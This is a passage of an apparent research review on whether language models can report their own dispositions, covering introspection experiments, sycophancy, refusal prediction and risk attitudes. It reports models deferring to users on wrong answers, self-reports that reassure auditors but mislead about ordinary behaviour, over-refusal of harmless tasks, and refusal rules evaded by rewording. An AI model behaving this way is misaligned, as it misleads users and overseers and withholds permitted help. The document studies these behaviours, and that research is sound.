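The data showed no such bonus. Agreement was higher between more similar models, but a model's judgments fit its own probabilities no better than those of a nearly identical model. When the comparison was with unrelated models, a model's judgments fit its own probabilities slightly less well than similarity predicted. Even when both came from the same model, the correlation between judgments and probabilities never exceeded 0.25. A second experiment, on choosing the next word of a text, gave the same result.

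Song and colleagues show that outperforming a very different model isn't enough to prove privileged access. They didn't train their models to predict themselves, and they acknowledge that larger, closed models might do better, so their study doesn't refute Binder and colleagues.

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, replies that a model does gain knowledge from its similarity to itself. It can use learned concepts that other models don't have, which Lindsey regards as a form of privileged access. Using these concepts doesn't show that the model observes its own processing, so Lindsey calls it self-modeling and reserves "introspection" for access to internal states.

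The disagreement is partly about who counts as an outsider. A nearly identical model could predict the model as well as it predicts itself, but a user or a competing model couldn't. Someone who wants accurate reports can accept either introspection or similarity as their source, provided the reports capture what is distinctive about the model. In Blandfort and Pawar's data, however, even similarity barely helped models predict their own rates.

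### What counts as introspection

Much of the debate depends on how researchers define introspection. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comsa and Shanahan (2025) proposed a lenient definition and illustrated it with sampling temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. They had a model write a short sentence about elephants and then judge whether its temperature was high or low. Under their definition, a correct judgment counts as introspection if the temperature helped cause it.

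Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object with an example. Someone takes a sleeping patient's temperature and shows the patient the thermometer when they wake up. The patient can then correctly report a fever, but only by reading an instrument that anyone in the room could read.

Song, Lederman and colleagues repeated the task with four GPT and Gemini models at 21 temperatures, asking for factual, neutral or "crazy" sentences. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after writing a crazy sentence and a low one after writing a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. They did no better than chance at judging either their own temperature or other models' temperatures.

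We can infer little about other internal states from this experiment, because the software applies the temperature after the network finishes its computation, so nothing in the network corresponds to the setting. The experiment does show how easily a model can appear to introspect by interpreting its own text.

The main definitions differ in how they treat such cases.

| Source | What counts as introspection | Does inferring a state from one's own text count? |
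|---|---|---|
| Comsa and Shanahan | An accurate report that the reported state helped to cause | Yes |
| Song, Lederman and colleagues | A process that reveals internal states more reliably than an outsider could with the same or less computation | No |
| Lindsey | An accurate report that depends on the state, reaches it internally and rests on an internal record of being in that state | No |
| Naphade and colleagues | Directly computing a property of one's own outputs or internal workings | No |

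Naphade and colleagues further divide introspection into policy introspection, which concerns what a model outputs, and mechanistic introspection, which concerns the internal mechanisms that produce the output. Policy introspection can be short-term (the next few words), long-term (properties that emerge only over a long stretch of output) or inverse (working out which prompt produced a given response).

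Models learn from text in which people constantly describe their inner states, so fluent self-description is weak evidence of introspection. Ackerman's *Introspection in LLMs* instead gives models tasks in which they must act on an internal state, much as researchers do with animals.

A disposition is how often a model behaves a certain way across many starting points. None of these definitions covers that, because they concern a state the model is in or the output it would produce from a given starting point.

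### Noticing a present state

Lindsey tested introspection more directly by changing a model's internal state and asking about it. For each of 50 words, Lindsey recorded the model's internal activity when someone asked about the word, then subtracted its average activity for other words to get a pattern that represents the concept. Lindsey then told the model that researchers might inject a "thought", added the pattern to its activity, and asked whether it noticed one.

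To succeed, the model had to report an injected thought before mentioning the concept and then name the concept correctly. The order matters because a model that has already mentioned the concept could infer the injection from its own words. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best settings. None of the released Claude models reported an injected thought in 100 trials without an injection. The injections also didn't make Opus 4.1 say yes more often to unrelated questions.

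Detecting an injected concept seems to be separate from identifying it. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injected 821 concepts into two large open models. Qwen3-235B detected up to 54% of injections, depending on the layer injected, but never named more than 14% of the concepts correctly, and 75% of its wrong guesses were "apple". At one setting, it also reported feeling as though it had hands in 29% of trials, so some of its reports of injections were clearly false. It reported injections more often than that, so Lederman and Mahowald conclude that some of the detection is real.

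*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traced Gemma 3 27B's detection of injected activity to a two-stage circuit. By default, one group of internal features makes the model deny noticing anything. Features in earlier layers respond to the injected activity and suppress that group. The ability comes from post-training. Before post-training, the model reported an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. In another model, OLMo, the ability first appeared after training on pairs of better and worse responses.

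Models may also detect more than they report. Removing the internal pattern behind refusals raised Gemma's detection rate from 11% to 64%, but also raised its false alarm rate from 0% to 7%. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) raised a Qwen model's detection rate from 0.3% to 39.9% by showing it a document arguing that AI introspection is possible. False alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

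Even a model with a reliable detector of this kind couldn't use it to report how often it gives in to users. The injected pattern is active while the model answers, but a tendency concerns many conversations that aren't taking place when someone asks about it. Similarly, people can notice that they are hungry now without knowing how often they snack.

### Teaching models to predict single answers

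Blandfort and Pawar directly tested whether learning to predict single answers teaches a model about its tendencies. They fine-tuned four models from different families on 30,000 examples based on Binder and colleagues' questions. Each example showed a prompt and asked the model to predict something about its next response, such as the second word. The researchers determined the correct answers by sampling the model's actual responses.

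They then tested the models on prompts about kinds of behavior left out of training. They also asked the models to predict their own rates of behavior, both from a description of the situation and from the exact test items. The table shows results before and after training. For rates, it gives the average correlation between predicted and measured behavior.

| Model | Single answers predicted correctly | Score from always giving the commonest answer | Rates, from descriptions | Rates, from exact items |
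|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 45.8% → 73.6% | 43.2% | 0.18 → 0.19 | 0.45 → 0.50 |
| Qwen3 30B | 34.2% → 70.2% | 42.6% | 0.13 → 0.20 | 0.23 → 0.24 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 52.9% → 64.7% | 38.7% | 0.03 → −0.03 | 0.20 → 0.14 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 62.2% → 71.4% | 38.4% | 0.02 → 0.04 | 0.40 → 0.33 |
| Average | 48.8% → 70.0% | 40.7% | 0.09 → 0.10 | 0.32 → 0.30 |

Training improved the models' predictions of single answers by 21 percentage points on average but hardly changed their predictions of rates. Their reports about using forbidden tools were as uninformative after training as before. Looking only at the single-answer scores could therefore lead a researcher to overestimate how much the models had learned about themselves.

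The study could have missed a small improvement, because each correlation averages only a few evaluations (three for DeepSeek) and the changes differ between models. Still, if the two abilities were the same, such a large gain in one should have produced a clear gain in the other. The gain in single-answer prediction also doesn't prove privileged access, because a second model trained on the same examples might have improved just as much.

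### Why a tendency is harder to read off

Blandfort and Pawar propose an explanation based on what a forward pass contains, which they label an interpretation and not a finding. Let p(s) be the probability that a model shows some behavior in situation s. Its rate over N situations is

rate = [p(s₁) + p(s₂) + … + p(s_N)] / N.

When a prompt presents one situation, the model's internal activity carries information about how it will respond. Training only has to connect that information to the prediction, so the model quickly learns to predict its response. But no single forward pass represents the average over all N situations. The model's weights determine that average only in the sense that you could calculate it by running the model in every situation.

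Similarly, a fluent speaker can say at once how they would phrase a request, but would have to count to learn what share of their sentences are questions. According to Blandfort and Pawar, fine-tuning can at most teach a model to associate a kind of situation with a number, as someone might memorize a statistic about themselves.

The explanation fits the reports based on descriptions well, because a description contains none of the individual situations. It fits the reports based on exact items less well. The models predicted each of those items separately, so training on single answers should have helped, but it didn't.

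Blandfort and Pawar suggest that the models were already running each item internally, and that the remaining difficulty is random variation in their responses. But before training, Llama barely did better than always guessing the most common answer, and Qwen did worse. A simpler possibility is that the models learned to predict particular properties of their responses, such as the second word, and that this skill doesn't extend to predicting whether they will give way to a user. The models in Binder and colleagues' study failed on tasks unlike those they were trained on, which also points to this explanation.

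Some tendencies may also be present in every forward pass. Lindsey describes experiments in which researchers fine-tuned models to make risky choices, and the models then described themselves as risk-seeking. Another group produced the same self-awareness by adding a single fixed pattern to a model's internal activity. Such a pattern is present in every situation, so a model could in principle detect it without averaging anything. It isn't clear whether ordinary post-training creates dispositions of this kind.

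Blandfort and Pawar suggest having a model write out its answer to an item before converting it into a prediction, which would show whether models can simulate themselves but don't do so unprompted. They also suggest comparing predictions made one item at a time with a single prediction made after seeing all the items. If combining situations is the obstacle, the single prediction should be worse, even though the model has the same information.

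The most direct test would be to train a simple readout on an open model's internal activity to predict the model's measured rates. If the readout predicted them well, the information would be available inside the model, and the problem would be getting the model to report it.

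## Deference to the user

Deference is yielding to the user's wishes, opinions or authority. A model defers when it shortens an essay on request or withdraws a correct answer because the user objects. Developers train assistants to follow such requests and try to stop them from abandoning correct answers, so a single self-rating for deference would combine behavior developers want with behavior they don't.

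### Four kinds of deference

| Kind | Example | What an observer must know to recognize it | How people value it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | Keeping an essay to 200 words | The request | Good, unless the request is harmful |
| Withholding judgment | Editing a business plan without mentioning that it will lose money | What the model could have pointed out | Mixed |
| Agreeing with opinions | Calling an act wrong because the user does | What the model answers when the user gives no opinion | Bad in principle, but often pleasant |
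| Dropping a correct answer | Accepting that 7 × 8 is 54 after an objection | The correct answer and the model's first reply | Bad |

Only the first kind is fully visible in an ordinary conversation. An observer can't recognize agreement as deference without knowing what the model would have answered if the user hadn't given an opinion, and users rarely ask the same question twice. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) therefore counts agreement with a false claim as sycophantic only when the model answers a neutral version of the question correctly. It treats exaggerated praise as a separate behavior because a model can flatter users and still correct them.

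The kinds of deference can also occur at very different rates. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites one study in which models switched from a correct to an incorrect answer in 14.7% of cases after a user disagreed. In another, a remark such as "I believe the answer is X" led models to agree with wrong beliefs 63.7% of the time. Some of the gap may come from differences between the studies, but it would not be safe to estimate one rate from the other.

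People don't dislike sycophancy as consistently as the word suggests. The same paper notes that users rated sycophantic responses as higher in quality. Of the three facets of sycophancy in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people viewed excitement positively but not obsequiousness. If post-training rewards responses that people enjoy and self-descriptions that they approve of, a model could learn to defer to users and also to deny that it does.

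The text of a response may not show which kind of deference produced it. *Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) compared three hypothesized modes of sycophancy across 948 situations involving social pressure. A classifier given only the text identified the mode 57.8% of the time, whereas the model's internal activity separated the modes perfectly from layer 14 onward. This separation does not establish that a model can describe the difference in words.

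Studies of self-reports have measured different kinds of deference. Contreras's deference factor mostly covers staying within the request and withholding judgment, while Blandfort and Pawar tested whether models drop correct answers. The experiments below test agreement with the user's opinions.

### Personality scores and sycophancy

Agreeable people tend to conform, so a personality questionnaire might identify deferential models. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea with 12 models. It compared their questionnaire scores for the Big Five traits and self-control with their behavior in tasks adapted from psychology, including one on sycophancy. Only about 24% of the associations between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% were in the direction that research on people predicts, and chance alone would produce 50%.

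They also told models to play an agreeable character. The models' self-reported agreeableness scores then rose so much that it was easy to tell from them which runs used the character (a coefficient of 3.95 in a logistic regression). Sycophancy was almost no help in identifying those runs (0.03), although the coefficient varied from −0.05 to 0.32 with the method used to write the character. Such a prompt would change how a model describes itself far more than how readily it gives in to users.

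Two features of this study could explain the poor predictions. The questionnaire measured broad traits, which predict specific behavior only weakly even in people, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20. The models also filled in the questionnaire in one conversation and did the tasks in another, so their earlier answers weren't in context during the tasks. Kocielnik and colleagues, a team that includes most of the same researchers, varied both features in tests of 11 models.

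### Asking about one specific behavior

Their specific questions were based on the theory of planned behavior, which the psychologist Icek Ajzen developed to predict what people do. According to the theory, the best predictor of an action is whether the person intends to do it. That intention depends on whether the person thinks the action is a good idea (attitude), feels that others expect it (subjective norm), and believes they can do it (perceived control). In people, intentions correlate with later behavior at about 0.47.

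The theory also requires questions to specify the action and the setting. A Big Five item covers whether the model is "helpful and unselfish with others". The corresponding sycophancy item reads "I intend to follow independent judgement consistently when answering moral dilemmas", and then names the study. Models rated such items from 1 to 7.

The questionnaire for each task had two versions that described different policies. For sycophancy, one described using independent judgment and the other deferring to the user when uncertain. The models answered each version under 27 combinations of sampling settings and system prompts.

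The four tasks measured behavior as follows:

- **Sycophancy:** The model gave a yes-or-no answer to each of 52 moral dilemmas. It then saw each dilemma again with a user's remark in favor of the opposite answer. The score was the share of answers that it changed to match the user.
- **Honesty:** The model answered 30 factual questions, rated its confidence, and rated it again after seeing its answer. This tests how well the model judges and reports its own certainty, not whether it lies.
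- **Risk-taking:** In each of 20 rounds of a card game, the model chose how many of 32 cards to turn over. Each card could add to its winnings, but a loss card wiped them out.
- **Implicit bias:** The model assigned words such as "joy" and "hatred" to social groups such as Black and White, and the score measured how far its choices followed stereotypes.

Half the runs put the questionnaire and the task in the same conversation, and half put them in separate ones. The table gives average correlations within each model. The last two columns show how closely the ratings and the behavior in one set-up matched those in the other.

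| Task | Ratings and behavior, same conversation | Ratings and behavior, separate conversations | Stability of ratings | Stability of behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | 0.59 | −0.02 |
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.52 | 0.98 |

Within one conversation, models' answers to specific questions predicted their sycophancy, on average, about as well as people's intentions predict their behavior. The correlation varied widely between models, from 0.95 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to −0.40 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Broad personality traits predicted almost nothing, with no average correlation above 0.07 on any task, even when the model could see its questionnaire answers.

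In separate conversations, the link between specific questions and sycophancy disappeared. Most of the link for honesty remained, but three models with correlations of 0.86 to 0.97 accounted for much of it, and seven others had correlations of 0.15 or below.

### How the questionnaire changed the behavior

The models gave themselves fairly similar sycophancy ratings in the two set-ups, but their behavior changed, so unstable self-reports don't explain the collapse. The next table shows how often they gave in to the user, averaged across all models.

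| What came before the dilemmas in the conversation | Answers changed to match the user |
|---|---|
| Questions about independent judgment | 0% |
| Big Five questionnaire | 17% |
| Questions about deferring when uncertain | 43% |
| No questionnaire | 55% |

Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that models tend to adopt a policy when asked to evaluate it. This fits the gap between 0% and 43%, but it doesn't explain why even models asked about deferring were less deferential than models given no questionnaire. Any self-description may make a model more independent for the rest of the conversation, and questions about independence may have the strongest effect.

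Qwen3 235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 gave in on most dilemmas without a questionnaire, but hardly ever did when the conversation began with questions about independence. An auditor who asked these models about their independence and then tested them in the same conversation would find both their answers and their behavior reassuring. Users don't begin with a questionnaire, so they would see the models give in far more often than the auditor did.

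Schwitzgebel's objection to Vazire's speech experiment applies here too. Researchers can't erase a person's memory of the questionnaire, but they can easily start a new conversation with a model.

### Reading the two correlations

The scoring makes both sycophancy correlations harder to interpret. Kocielnik and colleagues scored behavior by how closely it followed the policy in the questionnaire. In the same conversation, the observations form two clusters, one for each policy, so the correlation of 0.47 mostly reflects the difference between the two versions of the questionnaire. Among runs with the same version, higher ratings didn't consistently go with closer adherence.

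A further check compared the two versions under otherwise identical settings. If ratings track behavior closely, larger changes in the ratings should come with larger changes in how often the model gives in. For sycophancy, the correlation between these changes was −0.02 (interval −0.14 to 0.09). For risk-taking it was 0.46, so those ratings tracked behavior more finely, even though the main correlation was smaller.

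In separate conversations, the task never mentions a policy. Suppose a model gives in to the user on 80% of the dilemmas. Its behavior scores 0.8 against the policy of deferring and 0.2 against the policy of independent judgment. If the model rates independent judgment higher, the correlation between its ratings and its behavior scores is negative. The correlation is positive for a second model that has the same ratings but gives in on only 20%. One would expect an average near zero if most models rate independent judgment higher but only some of them act that way.

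Under this scoring, each model's two scores average 0.5 however often it defers, so the separate conversations also can't show whether self-reports rank the models correctly by how much they defer. Within the same conversation, models with stronger stated intentions did not clearly follow them more closely (a standardized slope of 0.16, with an interval from −0.25 to 0.57).

The negative link for implicit bias has a similar explanation. Models' ratings changed considerably with the policy described in the questionnaire, but the models sorted the words in much the same stereotyped way. When the researchers compared matched settings, the link became weakly positive (0.16). The main result is therefore better evidence that models endorse being unbiased while still showing bias than that a stronger intention to avoid bias makes them more biased.

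### Which behavior a report can predict

Kocielnik and colleagues propose two reasons why a model's self-report may match its behavior. The report and the behavior may both come from something lasting in the model, such as the effects of training, or the report may influence the behavior because it is still in the conversation. Only the first kind of match helps predict what the model will do in other conversations.

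They estimated which of the two dominates by measuring how far the change of policy moved the ratings and the behavior, each in standard deviations:

R = shift in ratings / shift in behavior.

For sycophancy, the ratings moved by 0.92 and the behavior by 7.50, so R is 0.12. A low value means the questionnaire moved the behavior much more than it moved the ratings. R is 0.56 for risk-taking, 2.05 for honesty and 4.07 for implicit bias. The four tasks fall in the same order when ranked by the absolute size of their correlations in separate conversations. With only four tasks, two unrelated orders would match one time in 24, so the pattern is suggestive.

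A model's self-report can predict only behavior that is stable outside the conversation in which the model gives the report. Stability isn't sufficient, though, since implicit bias was the most stable of the four behaviors and the self-reports predicted it in the wrong direction.

These results also do not show that deference varies at random in ordinary use. The study compared conversations with and without a questionnaire, and a model could behave very consistently across those without one. In Blandfort and Pawar's test, models largely shared the same pattern in dropping correct answers, so at least this kind of deference is regular enough to predict.

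The newer study therefore revises Han and colleagues' conclusion without overturning it. Personality scores fail to predict behavior even when the questionnaire and the task are in the same conversation, so separating the two isn't the only cause. More specific questions can predict behavior much better, and for confidence some of that benefit lasts into a new conversation. For sycophancy, neither kind of question predicted what a model did in a conversation without the questionnaire.

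### Personas and the two consistent models

A model with a definite character might behave more consistently. Kocielnik and colleagues tested this by replacing the 27 combinations of settings with 30 short character descriptions, such as "A bus driver who dislikes gossipy politicians". The characters made self-reports more repeatable, raising the correlation between stated intentions in the two set-ups from 0.53 to 0.67 across the four tasks.

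Behavior did not follow. In separate conversations, the correlation for sycophancy moved from −0.07 to 0.09, still indistinguishable from zero, and the one for honesty fell from 0.53 to 0.38. But a description of a bus driver contains little information about how readily the driver gives in to other people. The agreeable character in Han and colleagues' study was a more relevant test for sycophancy, but it also had little effect.

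When the researchers pooled the four tasks, only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive correlation in separate conversations. Haiku's fell from 0.75 to 0.65, while Llama's rose from 0.38 to 0.66. With the characters, both correlations were lower but still positive (0.40 for Haiku and 0.50 for Llama). Qwen3 235B's correlation dropped from 0.72 to −0.14, although its links between traits and behavior had fit the human pattern best in Han and colleagues' study.

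These pooled figures don't show that either model reliably reports its own deference, because both models' very high correlations on the honesty task raise the average. And when Blandfort and Pawar questioned Llama 3.3 70B, it reported that it would never abandon a correct answer in any subject.

### Does a deferential model defer about itself?

If a model tends to give users the answer they seem to want, it may also describe itself the way they seem to want. It might admit to flattering users when someone complains about flattery, but deny it when someone praises its independence. A direct test would vary what the questioner appears to believe and check whether the models that yield most on other subjects also change their self-descriptions most. Existing experiments cover only parts of this test.

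*LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (Szeider, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that suggestion can change a self-report. Four models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, tried to submit data to a system that rejected every attempt. With each action, they had to rate their strain from 1 to 7. They could also use a tool that was described as relieving strain but did nothing for the task.

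After using the tool, the models lowered their ratings by 1.17 points on average, although no run succeeded. A neutral tool that checked the system's status had a smaller effect in all four models. Ratings still fell by 1.29 points when the original tool returned a neutral message, so its description alone was enough to lower them. In two of the models, the effect persisted even after Szeider told them to ignore such language and rate only their progress.

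The ratings thus depended more on what the text implied than on how the task was going. But they were about a temporary state, and the suggestion came from a tool description rather than a user's opinion. A general sensitivity to context could produce the same result without any tendency to please the questioner.

Models also sometimes confess to traits they weren't trained to have. *Did you lie?* (2026) reports that Llama 3.3 70B falsely confessed to four traits, including inventing citations and promoting itself, on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions. Two Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%. Some of Llama's confessions could be true, because the paper counts a confession as false if the model had no special training in the trait, and an ordinary model may well invent citations.

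Other evidence makes it less likely that models simply endorse whatever a questionnaire proposes. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) asked five models about legal texts in several ways, such as whether they agreed that a passage had some property and whether they disagreed. In English, most models leaned toward "no" on both questions, which is contradictory. The models are now old, and the questions were about documents rather than the models themselves.

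Suggestibility seems to vary between models. *Eleos AI Research*, a summary of an outside group's interviews with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model was significantly less suggestible than Claude Opus 4 on questions about its own welfare. The interviews didn't test whether its descriptions of its behavior were also more accurate, and a model that resists suggestion can still give every user the same wrong answer.

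## Caution, refusal and risk

Caution is a tendency to refuse, hedge, warn or choose the safer option, and a model can do one of these without the others. Suppose a user wants to put all their savings into one company's shares. A model may refuse to discuss the plan, discuss it but add a page of warnings, or advise the user to wait a month. If the user puts the model in charge of the account, it may buy the shares or leave the money in the bank. A model that never refuses a request might still leave the money in the bank every time. A single rating of the model's caution therefore doesn't correspond to any one behavior.

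### Cautious choices without refusals

Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, measured how cautious models are in their choices. They offered models either a fixed number of tokens or a coin flip that paid 20 tokens or nothing, an average of 10. They varied the fixed amount to find the certainty equivalent, the point at which a model switched from the coin flip to the fixed amount. A low certainty equivalent means the model gives up average winnings for certainty. Because the fixed amount rose in steps of one token, a value of 9.5 counts as neutral toward risk.

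| Model | Choosing for itself | Choosing for a person | Choosing for another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.50 | 9.48 | 9.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |

When the gambles were in tokens and the model chose for a person, Opus 5 gave up about a fifth of the average winnings for certainty, while Sonnet 5 gave up almost nothing. When the gambles were in dollars, Sonnet 5 gave up more than Opus 5. As the average value of the gamble rose from $10 to $10 million, the share given up grew from about 5% to 15% for Opus 5 and from 10% to 24% for Sonnet 5.

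The models' attitude to risk also depended on what the choice was about. Opus 5 was strongly risk-averse in six of 13 realistic scenarios. In one, it preferred the certainty of making 14 of every 100 decisions without human review to an even chance of making 80 or 10. GPT-5.6 Sol based its choices on the average outcome in nearly every scenario, except when investing a pension fund.

Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 each refused none of roughly 18,000 calls, so counting refusals would make them look equally cautious. Claude Opus 5.5 refused so often that Mikaelson and colleagues left it out of the comparison. When it played the token game for itself and nothing depended on the tokens, it refused every call. In the scenario about its own autonomy, it refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first in the prompt and 1% when the sure option did.

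Some refusals may not come from the model. Opus 5.5's refusals arrived as a safety-filter code with no reason given, and if that filter is separate software, the model has no means of detecting how often it causes a refusal. Refusals can also depend on the product through which the model is used. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.1 to score the reliability of a pseudo-scientific statement about human populations. The model refused in all 15 runs on the website and in none through the programming interface.

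Researchers also disagree about when a warning counts as a refusal. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) counts a response as a refusal only if the assistant states that it can't or won't help, even if it then helps. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) told its raters to count responses as refusals if they dwell on risks without addressing the request. A lecture on chemical safety that never answers the question is a refusal under the second rule but not the first. Contreras's guardedness scale mixed several kinds of caution.

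### Advice that doesn't match the questionnaire

Taubenfeld and colleagues studied how careful models are when they advise other people. They started from 260 questionnaire statements about empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness, and kept the 155 that they could turn into advice. For example, they reworded "When I am upset at someone, I try to put myself in his shoes" to say that the model recommends doing this. Another model wrote 16 dilemmas for each statement, and three people checked each dilemma. The 25 models in the study rated the reworded statements, so the questionnaire covered the same kind of advice as the dilemmas.

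The researchers limited the comparison with self-ratings to dilemmas on which fewer than 70% of human annotators agreed. A model that generally recommends patience may sensibly drop that advice when nearly everyone would act immediately, and including such cases would make an accurate self-rating look wrong.

Models often agreed that people should think before acting, and every model rated itself below 4 out of 7 for impulsiveness. But most models recommended the impulsive option in more than half of the dilemmas, compared with about 42% for the annotators. The comparison is rough because the annotators' figure covers all the dilemmas, including those where people agreed.

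The rankings are stronger evidence because every model faced the same dilemmas, and self-ratings were often wrong about them on all four traits. Assertiveness includes challenging authority and standing up for one's rights, so assertive advice is often less cautious. A user asked Gemini 3 Flash whether to confront a colleague who was spreading damaging lies in an office that disliked conflict. The model advised letting it go, while 80% of annotators preferred an immediate confrontation. Models can therefore be too cautious about a conflict, as well as too hasty about a cheap flight.

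Taubenfeld and colleagues also tested whether each model more often gave the kinds of advice it endorsed most strongly. The relationship was inconsistent, and for several traits it was negative. They interpreted the negative results as a sign that the ratings carry little information, not as evidence that models reliably do the opposite of what they say.

However, the test prevents hedging, which is one form of caution. The prompt limited replies to two sentences and required the model to recommend exactly one action. Without that instruction, most models usually replied that both options were possible. A model that rates itself as unimpulsive may be describing this hedging, which a user would normally see.

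### Predicting a refusal

Refusals are easier to predict one request at a time. For *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) wrote 300 requests on ten sensitive topics, each in three wordings. The requests ranged from harmless educational questions to plainly harmful demands. Four models predicted whether they would refuse each request and rated their confidence, then received the same request in a new conversation. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions, with requests grouped by how often the model refused them.

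| Requests | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 93.0 | 95.7 | 88.9 | 80.0 |
| Almost always answered | 93.8 | 98.8 | 96.4 | 68.7 |
| Usually answered | 75.0 | 77.8 | 66.0 | 55.6 |
| Usually refused | 75.0 | 78.8 | 69.1 | 66.7 |
| Almost always refused | 100 | 96.5 | 95.8 | 98.9 |

Gondil separates the ability to tell the two outcomes apart from a lean toward one prediction. Let H be the share of refused requests for which the model predicted a refusal, F the share of answered requests for which it wrongly did so, and z the function that converts a share into standard deviations of a normal curve. Then

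sensitivity d′ = z(H) − z(F), and bias c = −½[z(H) + z(F)].

Sonnet 4 had a d′ of 3.51 and a c of −0.42, which means it predicted about 98.5% of its refusals and wrongly predicted refusal for about 9% of the requests it answered. The negative c means that it leaned toward predicting refusal, and 60 of its 63 errors were refusals that it predicted but didn't make. Llama leaned further the same way (−0.86), so both models overstated their own caution. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 leaned slightly toward predicting that they would answer.

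The drop in accuracy on borderline requests is smaller than it looks. Each model gave one response to each of three wordings, so its refusal rate for a request could only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. A model that always predicted its more common response to a borderline request would be right 67% of the time. GPT-5.2 scored about that, and the Claude models did somewhat better. Three responses also can't produce a refusal rate between 40% and 60%, so the scarcity of requests in that range doesn't support Gondil's conclusion that real ambiguity is rare.

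High overall accuracy doesn't show that a model knows its own limits, because an outsider could do nearly as well. Gondil had sorted the requests into five levels of harm, and reports refusal rates of 0.3% at the third level, which holds a third of the requests, and 57% at the fourth, which holds a sixth. Take a model with those rates that always answers the two mildest levels and always refuses the most harmful one. Someone who predicted refusal for the top two levels and an answer for the rest would have an accuracy of

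1 − (1/3 × 0.003 + 1/6 × 0.43) ≈ 0.93.

This rule uses only the apparent harm of the request. The study included no questions about AI agents in general, unlike Blandfort and Pawar's, and no model predicted another model's refusals. The models may simply have recognized requests that most assistants refuse.

The predictions could still help decide which requests need a human reviewer. When Sonnet 4.5 reported the highest confidence, which it did for 85% of requests, it was right 98.3% of the time. At its highest confidence, Llama was right only 76.3% of the time, which was below its overall accuracy.

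Accuracy also depended on what counted as a refusal. Gondil's main analysis counted partial refusals, in which a model declines one thing and offers another. Counting only full refusals changed the accuracy of the Claude and GPT models by 15 to 32 percentage points and put Llama (79.7%) ahead of GPT-5.2 (56.8%).

### Stated rules about refusal

Models do worse when they describe their refusals in general. In *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, Mittal (2026) asked four models to state their policy on each of 45 categories of harm, including any exceptions. Mittal then sent them 450 harmful prompts and 9,000 reworded versions in separate conversations.

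Llama 3.3 70B reported always refusing in 36 of the 45 categories, but its behavior in those categories matched that rule only 21% of the time. It refused 56% of the original prompts and 19% of the reworded ones. DeepSeek-V3.1 stated absolute rules for 34 categories, and its refusal rate fell from 66% to 14% when prompts were reworded. Both models' self-reports would reassure a safety team, but users could often get around the stated rules by rewording a request.

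OpenAI's o4-mini scored higher, with behavior that matched its stated rules 80% of the time, but this mostly shows that it refuses a lot. Every type of rule in the study predicted refusal on these harmful prompts, so a model could score perfectly by refusing them all, whatever exceptions it had stated. For 13 categories, o4-mini gave no policy clear enough to test.

A model that reads an actual request can predict well whether it will refuse just by judging how harmful the request sounds. Predicting from a category name is harder because the name leaves out the wording and context on which refusals depend.

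### Models trained to take risks

Models have reported one kind of risk-taking very accurately. *Tell me about yourself* (Jan Betley and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned some models on examples that always picked a risky option over a safe one, and others on examples that always picked the safe one. The examples never labeled the options or described a policy, but Lindsey reports that the models could afterward say which policy they had learned.

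Two groups have reproduced the result with small open models. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, trained Gemma 2 9B to make risky choices. They then asked it whether it preferred risk or safety, how they had fine-tuned it, and where it stood on a scale from 0 (completely risk-averse) to 100 (completely risk-seeking). All of its answers matched the training, even when that training made only a very simple change to a single layer of the network.

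Training in both directions is an important control, because a model that always called itself risky would be wrong after safe training. Bozoukov and colleagues also checked whether the training just makes a model report bad habits in general. They applied the internal change that produced accurate reports about risk to a model answering questions about whether it writes insecure code. Only 18–22% of its answers then described its code as insecure, compared with 85% after training on insecure code.

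*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explains how a model could report a policy that nobody described to it. Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuning Gemma 3 12B had, in effect, added one fixed pattern to its internal activity. In the version trained on safe choices, the words most closely associated with this pattern included "cautious" and "lowering". They suggest that the model already had an internal representation of risk that it used for many tasks, and that training pushed the model toward one end of it, changing both its choices and the words it used about itself. If so, the report is accurate because it has the same cause as the behavior, and the model doesn't need to observe its own choices.

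These questions are also much easier than the ones Taubenfeld and colleagues asked. A model trained to an extreme only has to report which way it leans, whereas ranking 25 ordinary models requires each to report how far it leans. The question "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" is also nearly the same as the training task.

### Why ordinary caution is harder to report

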